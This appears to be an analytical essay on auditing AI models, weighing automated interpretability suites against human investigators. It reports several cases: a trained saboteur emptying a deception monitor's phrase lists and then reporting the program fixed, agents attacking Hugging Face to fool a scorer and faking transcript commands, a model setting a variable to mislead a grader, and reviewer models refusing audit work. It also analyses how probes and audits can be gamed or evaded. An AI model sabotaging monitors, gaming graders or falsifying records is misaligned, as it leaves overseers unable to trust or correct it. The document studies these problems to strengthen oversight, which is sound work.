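A list of candidate answers also raised accuracy to between 53% and 65%, so a suite could do reasonably well on a narrow question with a few possible answers, such as which of four insurers a sales model favours. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list and no solved examples for setting a threshold. Torrielli and colleagues consider this the hardest case and the most important for auditing. They suggest ranking the oracle's answers by confidence and having a person check the top ones.

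### What the developers recommend, and what an unchecked report would contain

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed natural language autoencoders, read the explanations for general themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs across several tokens, because such claims were more often true in their tests. They treat the result as a hypothesis and test it by other means. For example, they searched the training data for the cause of the Russian replies.

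Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best for ordinary behaviour, where auditors need it least because they can easily check by other methods. For evaluation awareness, hidden goals and strategic deception, researchers know the truth only in models where they planted it. That seems too pessimistic about some positive findings. If an explanation suggests that a travel assistant favours one airline, an auditor can vary the fares and see what the assistant recommends. The objection is stronger for claims about motive. When Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro in a training task and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true, anyone could confirm both facts from the code, but only the autoencoder's text described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader.

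A push-button suite has no investigator to carry out these checks, so its report would be a collection of untested hypotheses. Software could do some of the filtering by dropping claims that appear at only one token, sampling each answer 20 times and comparing test transcripts with ordinary ones. This would remove many random errors, but a mistake that the tool makes consistently would pass every filter. Someone would still have to work out what else should be true if a hypothesis were right, and then test whether it is.

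If the explanations mention nothing suspicious, they give auditors no hypothesis to test. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that the tool reveals a model's true thoughts will take the absence of suspicious explanations as proof that nothing is wrong. In Anthropic's auditing game, agents with the autoencoder still missed the planted goal in at least 85% of runs. If a test missed 85% of flawed models and cleared 95% of sound ones, a clean result would lower a 10% chance of a flaw only to 9.0%. A suite could accurately report that the verbaliser's output mentioned no hidden goal at the layer and tokens examined, but this should barely change a regulator's estimate of the chance of a flaw.

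## What human investigators add to automated tests

A tester applies a procedure fixed in advance and records the result, while an investigator starts with a hypothesis, looks for evidence that would disprove it, follows up anything odd, and changes the plan as evidence comes in.

Suppose a deception probe gives high scores to a bank chatbot's answers about overdrafts. An investigator might suspect that the chatbot is hiding fees or that the probe is reacting to apologetic wording. The investigator could ask about an account with no overdraft fees, so the chatbot has no fees to hide. If the scores stay high, hidden fees are a poor explanation, and the investigator would next test the probe on apologetic answers about other subjects.

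The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise 43 times. The test result was that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine runs. Researchers then studied one of the nine transcripts in depth before turning to the other eight, to learn what the behaviour revealed about the model's alignment (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

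AI agents can do some of this work too, so the value of human investigators depends on what the agents still miss.

### Anthropic's sabotage audit

Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to write research code and help assess new models. A model could therefore sabotage the company by making its successors less safe. Anthropic audits each new model's behaviour before release. In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a lightweight version of that audit would catch a saboteur.

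The researchers started from an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's code. To make a saboteur, they told the model to sabotage Anthropic's work, let it plan in a private scratchpad, and then trained it on the resulting answers with the instructions and plans removed. The instructions for one saboteur were to do as much damage as possible, and those for two others were to sabotage subtly. The researchers also trained one of the subtle saboteurs on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically. The set also included two benign models.

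In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of suspicious phrases, so it could no longer detect deception, and reported that the program was fixed. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to evade an audit, so this was an easy version of the problem.

Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing agent, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, each describing something to try. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models as saboteurs or benign using Petri's output. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

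Catching all three saboteurs is consistent with a miss rate as high as 63%, by the formula for small samples. An auditor learns more from comparing this result with Petri's own conclusions. Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three, the one trained to do maximum damage.

### How averages and summaries hid the evidence

Petri had recorded plenty of evidence against the other two saboteurs. When it scored and summarised each transcript separately, it almost always identified the sabotage correctly. Some transcripts contained explicit statements of intent. The evidence was lost when Petri averaged the scores for each type of behaviour across thousands of transcripts and wrote one overall report.

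If a model commits sabotage in 20 of 2,100 transcripts, and an agent scores those 20 at 10 instead of 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, the model's average rises by less than 0.08. All five models in the audit, including the benign ones, also misbehaved in erratic ways unrelated to any plan, and Treutlein and colleagues think this may have obscured the sabotage. The overall reports also left out the incriminating transcripts.

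Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Many of the useful transcripts had scored highly for "unprompted bizarre behavior", a category that does not mention sabotage. But one benign model had an alarming transcript, in which it acted as a monitor and gave a clearly false report. Bowman could find no other clear examples of sabotage by that model. A suite that reported only each model's worst transcript might have flagged the model.

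The automated agent would have succeeded on its own if the researchers had compared the saboteurs with the ordinary released version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less. Some of Bowman's work also looks easy to automate. A second agent could read the 50 highest-scoring transcripts and search for more like them. The experiment therefore supports the need to go back to individual cases more strongly than the need for a human to do so.

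An auditor cannot identify some faults from any single transcript. For example, if a model sabotages its work only through errors that look like honest mistakes, the auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their auditing agents do this effectively.

### Would interpretability scores hide evidence in the same way?

In the sabotage audit, Petri and Bowman tested the models' behaviour, including their written reasoning, but did not examine their activations. Averaging could still hide a lie in the results of a probe that scores every token. If a model lies in one sentence of a long answer, the answer's average score may be low, and averaging again over all the suite's prompts could make the signal invisible.

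Averaging hides rare signals more than frequent ones. The constant traces that Minder and colleagues found in narrowly trained models were still detectable after averaging, but a goal that affects activations only in rare situations would barely change an average. A suite's makers can't know in advance which kind of flaw a model has, so their report should list the highest individual scores alongside the averages.

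But Bowman's method may work less well on those individual scores. Anyone who understands the code can see that emptying a monitor's lists is sabotage. By contrast, if a probe's highest score falls on the word "however" in a reply about parking permits, reading the reply may not show whether the model is deceiving anyone or the probe is wrong. In the UK sandbagging game, this kind of doubt led the human team to distrust its probes. An investigator who starts from activations will often need to run another experiment on the model to check a lead.

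So the warning about averages carries over to interpretability suites, but Bowman's success rate does not.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking benchmark when hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

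According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that the scorer would disqualify answers obtained by cheating. The investigators' conclusion differs from The Decoder's earlier report, citing OpenAI's early account, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

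The investigators also questioned the evidence they received. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators asked how OpenAI had built the dataset and pointed out gaps in it, whereas a push-button suite would have processed the transcripts without checking how they were chosen. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and, on the last visit, supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the action that wrote it. They estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

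Some of the records were also false, because agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. An automated search found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, but the investigators knew of several cases it had missed. All the faked entries they found were small, obvious trials.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in API credits. The investigators call these agents "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data while making a draft figure, and they did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

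The analysis agents also showed poor judgement. During the attack, one attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because the attacker had approval from the message board, but that approval had come from the other attackers.

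METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running GPT-5.6 Sol. But it thinks the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the available time without the analysis agents.

The human investigators were also limited in what they could examine. OpenAI agreed to seven questions and excluded others, such as how the behaviour had arisen in training. It had also deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators could not test their explanations on it. Their account of the agents' motives therefore rests on what the agents wrote at the time.

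### What outside reviewers found in Anthropic's risk reports

An outside reviewer can also examine the argument that connects a company's tests to its conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment in its models is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The argument rests partly on an alignment assessment, the kind of work tried out in the sabotage experiment. The report also lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

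Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

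A regulator would have to read past the two verdicts to see that Anthropic and METR disagreed. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it may not stay low when Anthropic trains a more capable model, even if every safety score stays the same. Jurkovic and colleagues reached this view without testing any models, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

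In May, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of AI automating research and development was very low. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November, after the reviewers had seen extensive non-public data. They agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

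Outsiders can't fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Another auditor could rerun a suite and compare the scores, but would find it much harder to retrace how METR weighed evidence the public cannot see.

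### The case for automated investigators

People can't read all the records that AI systems now produce. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. The first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 80 working years. Claude's review found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

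An earlier search by agents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of relevant ones. Anthropic found the missing set, which contained the fourth incident, while gathering material for outside reviewers at METR. However, only a much larger automated search could check for other gaps.

Human investigators are also few, and their independence is open to question. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR was aware that its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its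 conclusions.

Expert judgement can also be inconsistent. The human team in the UK sandbagging game became less suspicious of one sandbagging model after more work. Bowman was the only human auditor in the sabotage audit, so it can't show whether another auditor would have reached the same result.

Agents have become fairly good at judging individual transcripts. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested several models, including GPT-6 Astra, on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two newer Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the reviews when given the standard prompt, so a suite that relied on them could leave some transcripts unreviewed.

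Even an 80% detection rate would not solve the problem from the sabotage audit. Among 2,100 transcripts from a model that had committed no sabotage, a reviewer with that detection rate would wrongly flag about 105. If another model had committed sabotage in 20 of its 2,100 transcripts, the reviewer would flag about 120, and chance alone could explain the difference. Somebody would still have to read the flagged transcripts to tell real sabotage from false alarms. Hall and Thompson similarly conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but do not seem feasible where it is vital to catch nearly every case.

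Their experiment also uses human labels as the correct answers, so it can measure how closely agents reproduce people's judgements but not whether they improve on them. No study from 2026 appears to show agents matching skilled people across a whole blind audit. The human teams and agents that looked for a Claude model's planted goal in 2025 worked under different conditions, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Agents have become much stronger since then, but some tools that performed well on their own in AuditBench did not improve agents' results, which suggests that better tools alone may not make agents better investigators.

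A fair comparison would give people, agents, and people working with agents the same unfamiliar models and the same time limit, then count each group's wrong verdicts on both flawed and sound models. Some cases should have incomplete records, because METR learned much more about the Hugging Face attack after asking how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts.

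## How a required test becomes a formality

METR's investigators learned more about the Hugging Face attack by asking how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, although no rule required them to. When a law or contract requires a specific test, auditors have less reason to ask such questions. Checklist compliance means following a required procedure only to satisfy the requirement, whether or not the procedure still serves its purpose.

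A required test can become a formality in three ways. Developers may work to improve the score instead of the model. Auditors may run the required test and check nothing else. Readers may think a passing result means more than it does. A remedy for one may not help with the others. Keeping the test secret, for instance, makes it harder for developers to prepare, but a regulator could still misread the result.

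### When a probe score becomes a release condition

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Suppose a regulator lets a company release a model only if it passes a deception probe with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If the model had a 10% chance of being deceptive before the test, a pass would normally lower that to 1.2%. But the company has saved 20 checkpoints and tests them until one passes. If the model is deceptive and each checkpoint has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A model that isn't deceptive is almost certain to pass, so a pass now leaves an 8.9% chance that the model is deceptive.

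Nobody has falsified a score, and the probe is as accurate as ever on any single checkpoint. Real checkpoints resemble one another, so trying more of them would help the company less than if they were independent, but the company could also vary the prompts or the layer.

The company could also train the model to lower its probe score. The model might then stop deceiving people, or it might continue in a way that the probe does not detect. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to work out when penalizing detected cheating leads to concealment. Suppose open cheating on a task is worth 10 points and carries an expected penalty of 9, while concealed cheating avoids the penalty but loses 3 points to the effort of hiding it. Open cheating then earns 1 point and concealed cheating earns 7. If the system is very likely to solve the task, honest work might be worth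 9 points, and the penalty makes honesty the best choice. If it probably can't solve the task, honest work might be worth only 2, and the penalty replaces open cheating with concealed cheating.

Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs of language models. Some trained models had problems despite low probe scores, and Hochberg found these by rescoring the models' outputs on frozen representations, which training does not change. Finding other failures required checking the models' behaviour. An auditor could therefore keep an early copy of a model and run the finished model's answers through it, but would still need to test the finished model's behaviour. Similarly, in the unlearning experiment by Song and colleagues, the models trained to score better on the Jacobian lens recovered more of the forgotten facts.

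Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case of a fixed certification test missing a serious failure. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected the official laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed high emissions by driving cars fitted with portable instruments, which was not part of the official procedure. The comparison with AI is limited, because Volkswagen's deception was deliberate, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. There is also no instrument that measures deception directly, as there is for nitrogen oxides.

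### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, was the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor checks it for bias every year and they tell applicants that they use it. They also have to post a summary of the audit results on their websites.

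For a tool that selects applicants, the core of the audit is dividing each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

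In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for employers' audit reports and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers and notices from 13.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion, so the law might apply to only one of two employers using identical software. An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered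 the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, if not most, tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low.

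Many auditors did little beyond the required calculation. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined 116 audits and found serious problems with the data. The law allows auditors to use test data when they have too few real applicants, and some generated the scores in that data with a random number function. Random scores give every group roughly the same ratio, regardless of how the tool treats real people.

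Missing data were more common. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data had belonged to the group in question. If those applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

Some readers and companies still treated the audits as proof of fairness. News outlets described the law as requiring companies to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not report how many applicants were in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result in green. Diakopoulos describes strong audits as clear about the questions they leave out, their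 thresholds and the limits of their data, but a green box does not give readers any of this information.

The city's checks on employers were also weak. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints from the public to find violations, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It also had not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

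A law requiring interpretability tests might avoid some of these problems. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a regulator could list them and notice a missing report. But the companies might still be able to choose which models and versions to test. A regulator could also learn less from an interpretability test than from a hiring audit, even if the test were done exactly as required. A hiring auditor with complete data can count how many women a tool rejected, which is the outcome the law addresses, while a probe score is only indirect evidence of deception.

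### The case for standard tests

Some of the failures under Local Law 144 came from too little standardisation. By the law's definition an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one higher ratio in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors had chosen different comparison groups. This would not have happened if every auditor had used the same program. The auditing firm Eticas built such a program, ITACA_144. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes problems that automating the law's requirements exposed in its metrics, the groups it covers and the reliability of the data. A program that follows the law exactly will reproduce these problems each time it runs.

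Once a suite is built, rerunning it takes little effort. A company can run it after every update, and an auditor can rerun it to check the company's figures. Comparisons are harder when an AI agent chooses the tests. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), auditing agents based on GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 gave very different estimates of how often DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with harmful requests. A regulator comparing two companies' models would want to know that any difference in results came from the models and not from the auditing agents.

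Standard tests also give auditors less freedom to please their clients. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. A field experiment there, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), found that auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

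The researchers put 233 of 473 plants under a different system. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, the new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies rechecked some of the readings. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and Duflo and colleagues found that the plants reduced their pollution.

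Auditors can't skew the readings of an automated suite, but rerunning the suite is a weaker check than the one in Gujarat, because a flawed probe would give a second auditor the same wrong score. In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same chimney with a working instrument.

### Automating the procedure but not the judgement

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, and they also warn that audits could turn into a checkbox exercise. These positions are compatible because an auditor can automate how a test runs and still be free to decide whether it is the right test.

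Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors tick boxes and miss real risks when standards are too rigid, but that overly flexible standards let companies shop for a favourable opinion and auditors cut corners. Standards bodies also tend to take years to update their rules, while AI capabilities change within months. The paper therefore recommends setting goals that last and methods that can change. For example, a rule might require evidence that a model behaves the same way when it does not recognise a test, without specifying which probe to use. An auditor could run the best available tests automatically every night and replace them when better ones appear. People would also continue less structured testing, which can uncover kinds of failure that nobody has built a test for.

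The paper also recommends preregistration, in which auditors write down their questions, metrics and pass criteria before they see any results. This would address the problem of the 20 checkpoints if the company also had to name the checkpoint in advance. Auditors could still follow up on surprises, as long as they reported that work separately.

### Tests that developers have not seen

A held-out test uses prompts, or flawed models, that the developer has never seen. The developer cannot train a model on those prompts, so a good score is less likely to come from rehearsal. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' test material without consent. Auditors can also plant distinctive "canary" text in the test and look for it later to detect whether a model was trained on the test.

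If a test is secret, outside researchers can't check it for mistakes, and a company that fails may have no way to challenge the result. The auditor also needs a secure way to run the test on the company's hardware. Each result still reveals a little about the test, so a company that could submit 20 checkpoints and see every score could pick the best one. Auditors therefore have to limit the number of attempts and keep paying for new material. Even then, a model that has learned to recognise tests in general can recognise a new prompt as a test.

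### When random audits deter

Random selection lets an auditor examine a few cases in depth instead of all of them superficially. Gans and Holden (2026) analyse random audits with a theoretical model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* In the model, an AI agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and decides how much to conceal any violation. The company running the agent sets the chance of an audit. It also sets the penalty, because it writes the agent's training objective.

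Suppose a violation is worth 10 points more than the authorised action, and an audit detects half of all violations even when the agent does its best to conceal them. With an audit probability q and a penalty S, the violation does not pay if:

q × 0.5 × S ≥ 10

A penalty of 1,000 points would deter the agent even if the company audited only 2% of cases. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold: evidence of the violation remains even if the agent tries to hide it, the agent cannot learn beforehand whether it will be audited, and the penalty can be larger than the loss of the task's reward.

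The same example shows why each condition matters. If the agent can erase all the evidence by giving up 4 points, it gains 6 points from a concealed violation, whatever the penalty or the chance of an audit. If it can find out whether an audit is coming by giving up 1 point, it can limit its violations to cases that won't be audited, for an average gain of 10(1 − q) − 1. That gain stays positive until the company audits 90% of cases, whatever the penalty. If the agent can lose only the 10 points it gained, a violation is worth 5 points on average even when the company audits every case.

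More auditing can also produce worse evidence. It deters some agents but gives those that still break the rules more reason to hide it, so auditors can end up catching a smaller share of them. If a company doubled its audits and found fewer violations, a regulator could not tell from that alone whether the agents were behaving better or hiding more.

Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's internal grader did not perform the check the agents were trying to defeat, and the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter records. But the agents had little to lose, because the worst penalty they anticipated was disqualification and most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI had also set the grader in advance, which gave the agents a reason to investigate it. One remedy is to give agents some credit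 for stopping when they cannot solve a task by authorised means. Hochberg similarly finds that rewarding honest reports of failure need not encourage concealment.

The theory applies to agents that understand the audit and weigh its consequences. If a model deceives people out of habit, as Smith and colleagues think some models may, the prospect of an audit will not change its behaviour in the moment. Developers do weigh consequences, but a regulator cannot raise their fines without limit. Random audits of developers would work best if companies had to preserve old checkpoints and training logs, and the auditor chose which ones to examine only after receiving them.

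### Discretion and oversight of auditors

Random selection also sends auditors to many places where they are unlikely to find anything. In another experiment in India, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with a regulator to double the inspection rate at some plants, assigning the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's own inspectors concentrated on the plants they expected to be the dirtiest. They visited some of these plants ten times a year, but visited half of all plants less than once a year. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

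This favours giving AI auditors some discretion too, though pollution inspectors have a better idea of where to look. Inspectors can infer something about a plant's emissions from its equipment, fuel and past violations, while auditors know little about which models are likely to have hidden goals. Even so, the Indian regulator had poor information about pollution. Discretion also makes results harder to compare and gives an auditor who wants to keep a client more room to avoid awkward questions. Auditors could spend part of their time on cases they find suspicious and choose the rest at random, which would also show how much they miss by following their suspicions.

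A separate body can check whether auditors use their discretion well. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw the credentials of auditors who did not meet them. It could also have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, much as the independent agencies in Gujarat rechecked readings. For interpretability audits, the second team would need the freedom to use different tools, because otherwise it would only repeat the first team's errors.

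Such a body would need new laws, expert staff who could earn more at AI companies, and protection from the industries it oversees. It could also become a formality. New York already had an agency reviewing employers' bias audits, and the weakness of those reviews became public only when the comptroller's staff repeated them.

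## Which audit claims a suite could support, and on what conditions

A body that inspects auditors can catch a bad audit only if it knows which conclusions the tests can support. In 2025, two experts disagreed about this for interpretability tests. Dario Amodei thought looking inside models could become a reliable check-up, while Neel Nanda, who has led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, expected it to remain one imperfect safeguard among several.

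### Amodei's case for a "brain scan"

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, April 2025) describes the long-term aim as a "brain scan" that would very probably find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power.

The argument has three premises. First, behaviour is a poor guide to deception. Amodei compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach you something but is obviously unreliable. Second, a model's internals provide evidence independent of its behaviour. Training rewards outputs, so it may teach a model to appear well behaved, but it does not directly reward internals that look good under an interpretability tool. Third, the tools are improving fast enough. Amodei would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model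 problems" by 2027.

Amodei says developers should be very hesitant to train a model on the tools' readings if the claim of independence is to hold. They should also avoid consulting the readings too often during one training run, because each look leaks a little information about the test into the training.

In 2025 Amodei thought it was too early for governments to mandate such scans, since it was unclear what a law should require of companies. He preferred a rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release.

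Anthropic's plans have since broadened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and wants outside evaluators to assess how companies train models as well as the finished models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong.

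### Nanda's case for one layer among several

Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but now thinks its problems are as serious as those of behavioural testing. The tools miss things and mislabel some of what they find. Researchers have no ground truth for what happens inside a model, so they cannot tell how much of it they have understood. Models also seem to contain a "long tail" of messy, half-learned heuristics alongside their cleaner mechanisms. A capable model might learn to compute in ways the tools cannot interpret.

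Nanda also asks how anyone could prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception, since an auditor who understood 99% of the model might still have missed one.

Nanda concludes that current lines of research, whether or not they use interpretability, will not produce highly reliable safeguards against AI systems much more intelligent than people. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough definition of high reliability. He still wants developers to use interpretability. A probe that needs little compute could check everything a model does and trigger a more compute-intensive test when it flags something, and even a weak tool is useful if its mistakes differ from those of the other tools.

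He was not very confident in this forecast, and made an exception for a future in which huge numbers of AI systems do the research. That exception matters more now, because Amodei reports that AI's growing ability to build its successors has drastically sped up progress since the summer of 2026. The models that auditors examine are also becoming more capable as a result.

### Which premises the evidence supports

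The evidence is mixed on whether behaviour is a poor guide. Models do recognise tests, but the best tools in AuditBench used only the model's text. In 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to be the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence of dangerous AI. But one of the two things that persuaded him to call for a slower pace was the Hugging Face attack, which investigators reconstructed from the agents' messages and actions.

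Before treating an interpretability tool's readings as independent evidence, an auditor needs to know whether the developer trained the model against that tool. Apollo Research argues that training can suppress a signal in a model's activations less easily than it can change the model's outputs. But in Song and colleagues' unlearning experiment, training against the Jacobian lens made the lens's scores misleading.

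The pace of improvement is a forecast. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had found about 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion, which would make the catalogue at most about 3% complete. Natural language autoencoders do not need such a catalogue, but agents using one of these autoencoders still missed a planted goal in most runs. Anthropic's deadline is either a few weeks or about a year away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year.

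Even if Anthropic meets its goal of detecting "most" problems, a clean result may be weak evidence that a model is sound. A suite that caught only 51% of flawed models would still detect "most" problems. If it also cleared 95% of sound models, a model with a 10% chance of being flawed before testing would still have a 5.4% chance after a clean result.

Several of Nanda's objections are empirical too, and better tools could weaken them. Researchers may learn to read the messy parts of a model, or find that models rarely hide their computations. But proving a negative is difficult with any tool, and every method of judging a model's motives, including reading what it writes, has no known correct answers to check against.

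Nanda's threshold would also be hard to verify for any method. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses fewer than 0.1% of flawed models, researchers would have to run it on about 3,000 independent flawed models without a miss, and AuditBench has 56. Audits therefore can't yet support claims that need this much reliability, even if a good enough tool already exists.

Amodei and Nanda agree more about the value of positive findings. Both are more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model has a problem than to show that it has none.

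### Five claims, from least to most demanding

Suppose version 5.1 of a coding assistant sometimes deleted failing tests and reported that they had passed. The company has retrained it, and an auditor is examining version 5.2.

The easiest claim to support is that the suite found something specific, such as a component that becomes active just before the assistant misreports a test result. The auditor can repeat the task, compare the report with the code, and suppress the component to see whether the false reports stop. A suite can support such claims today if someone runs these checks.

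A claim that version 5.2 differs internally from version 5.1 is harder to interpret. Any training changes a model's activations, and refitting a probe can change its scores even if the model's behaviour stays the same. The auditor therefore needs to know how much the scores usually change after a harmless update. A larger change shows the auditor where to investigate, but not whether the new version is worse. Finding no change is even less informative, because Minder and colleagues found few or no traces of broad chat training.

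To claim that a known flaw is absent, the auditor has to know how often the suite misses it. Version 5.1, which has the natural flaw, is one test case, and researchers can build others in different ways. The company may have hidden the flaw instead of removing it, so the auditor could also use Kane and colleagues' limited fine-tuning to test how easily it returns. A suite could support this claim if it has been through a good trial, though few suites or tools have.

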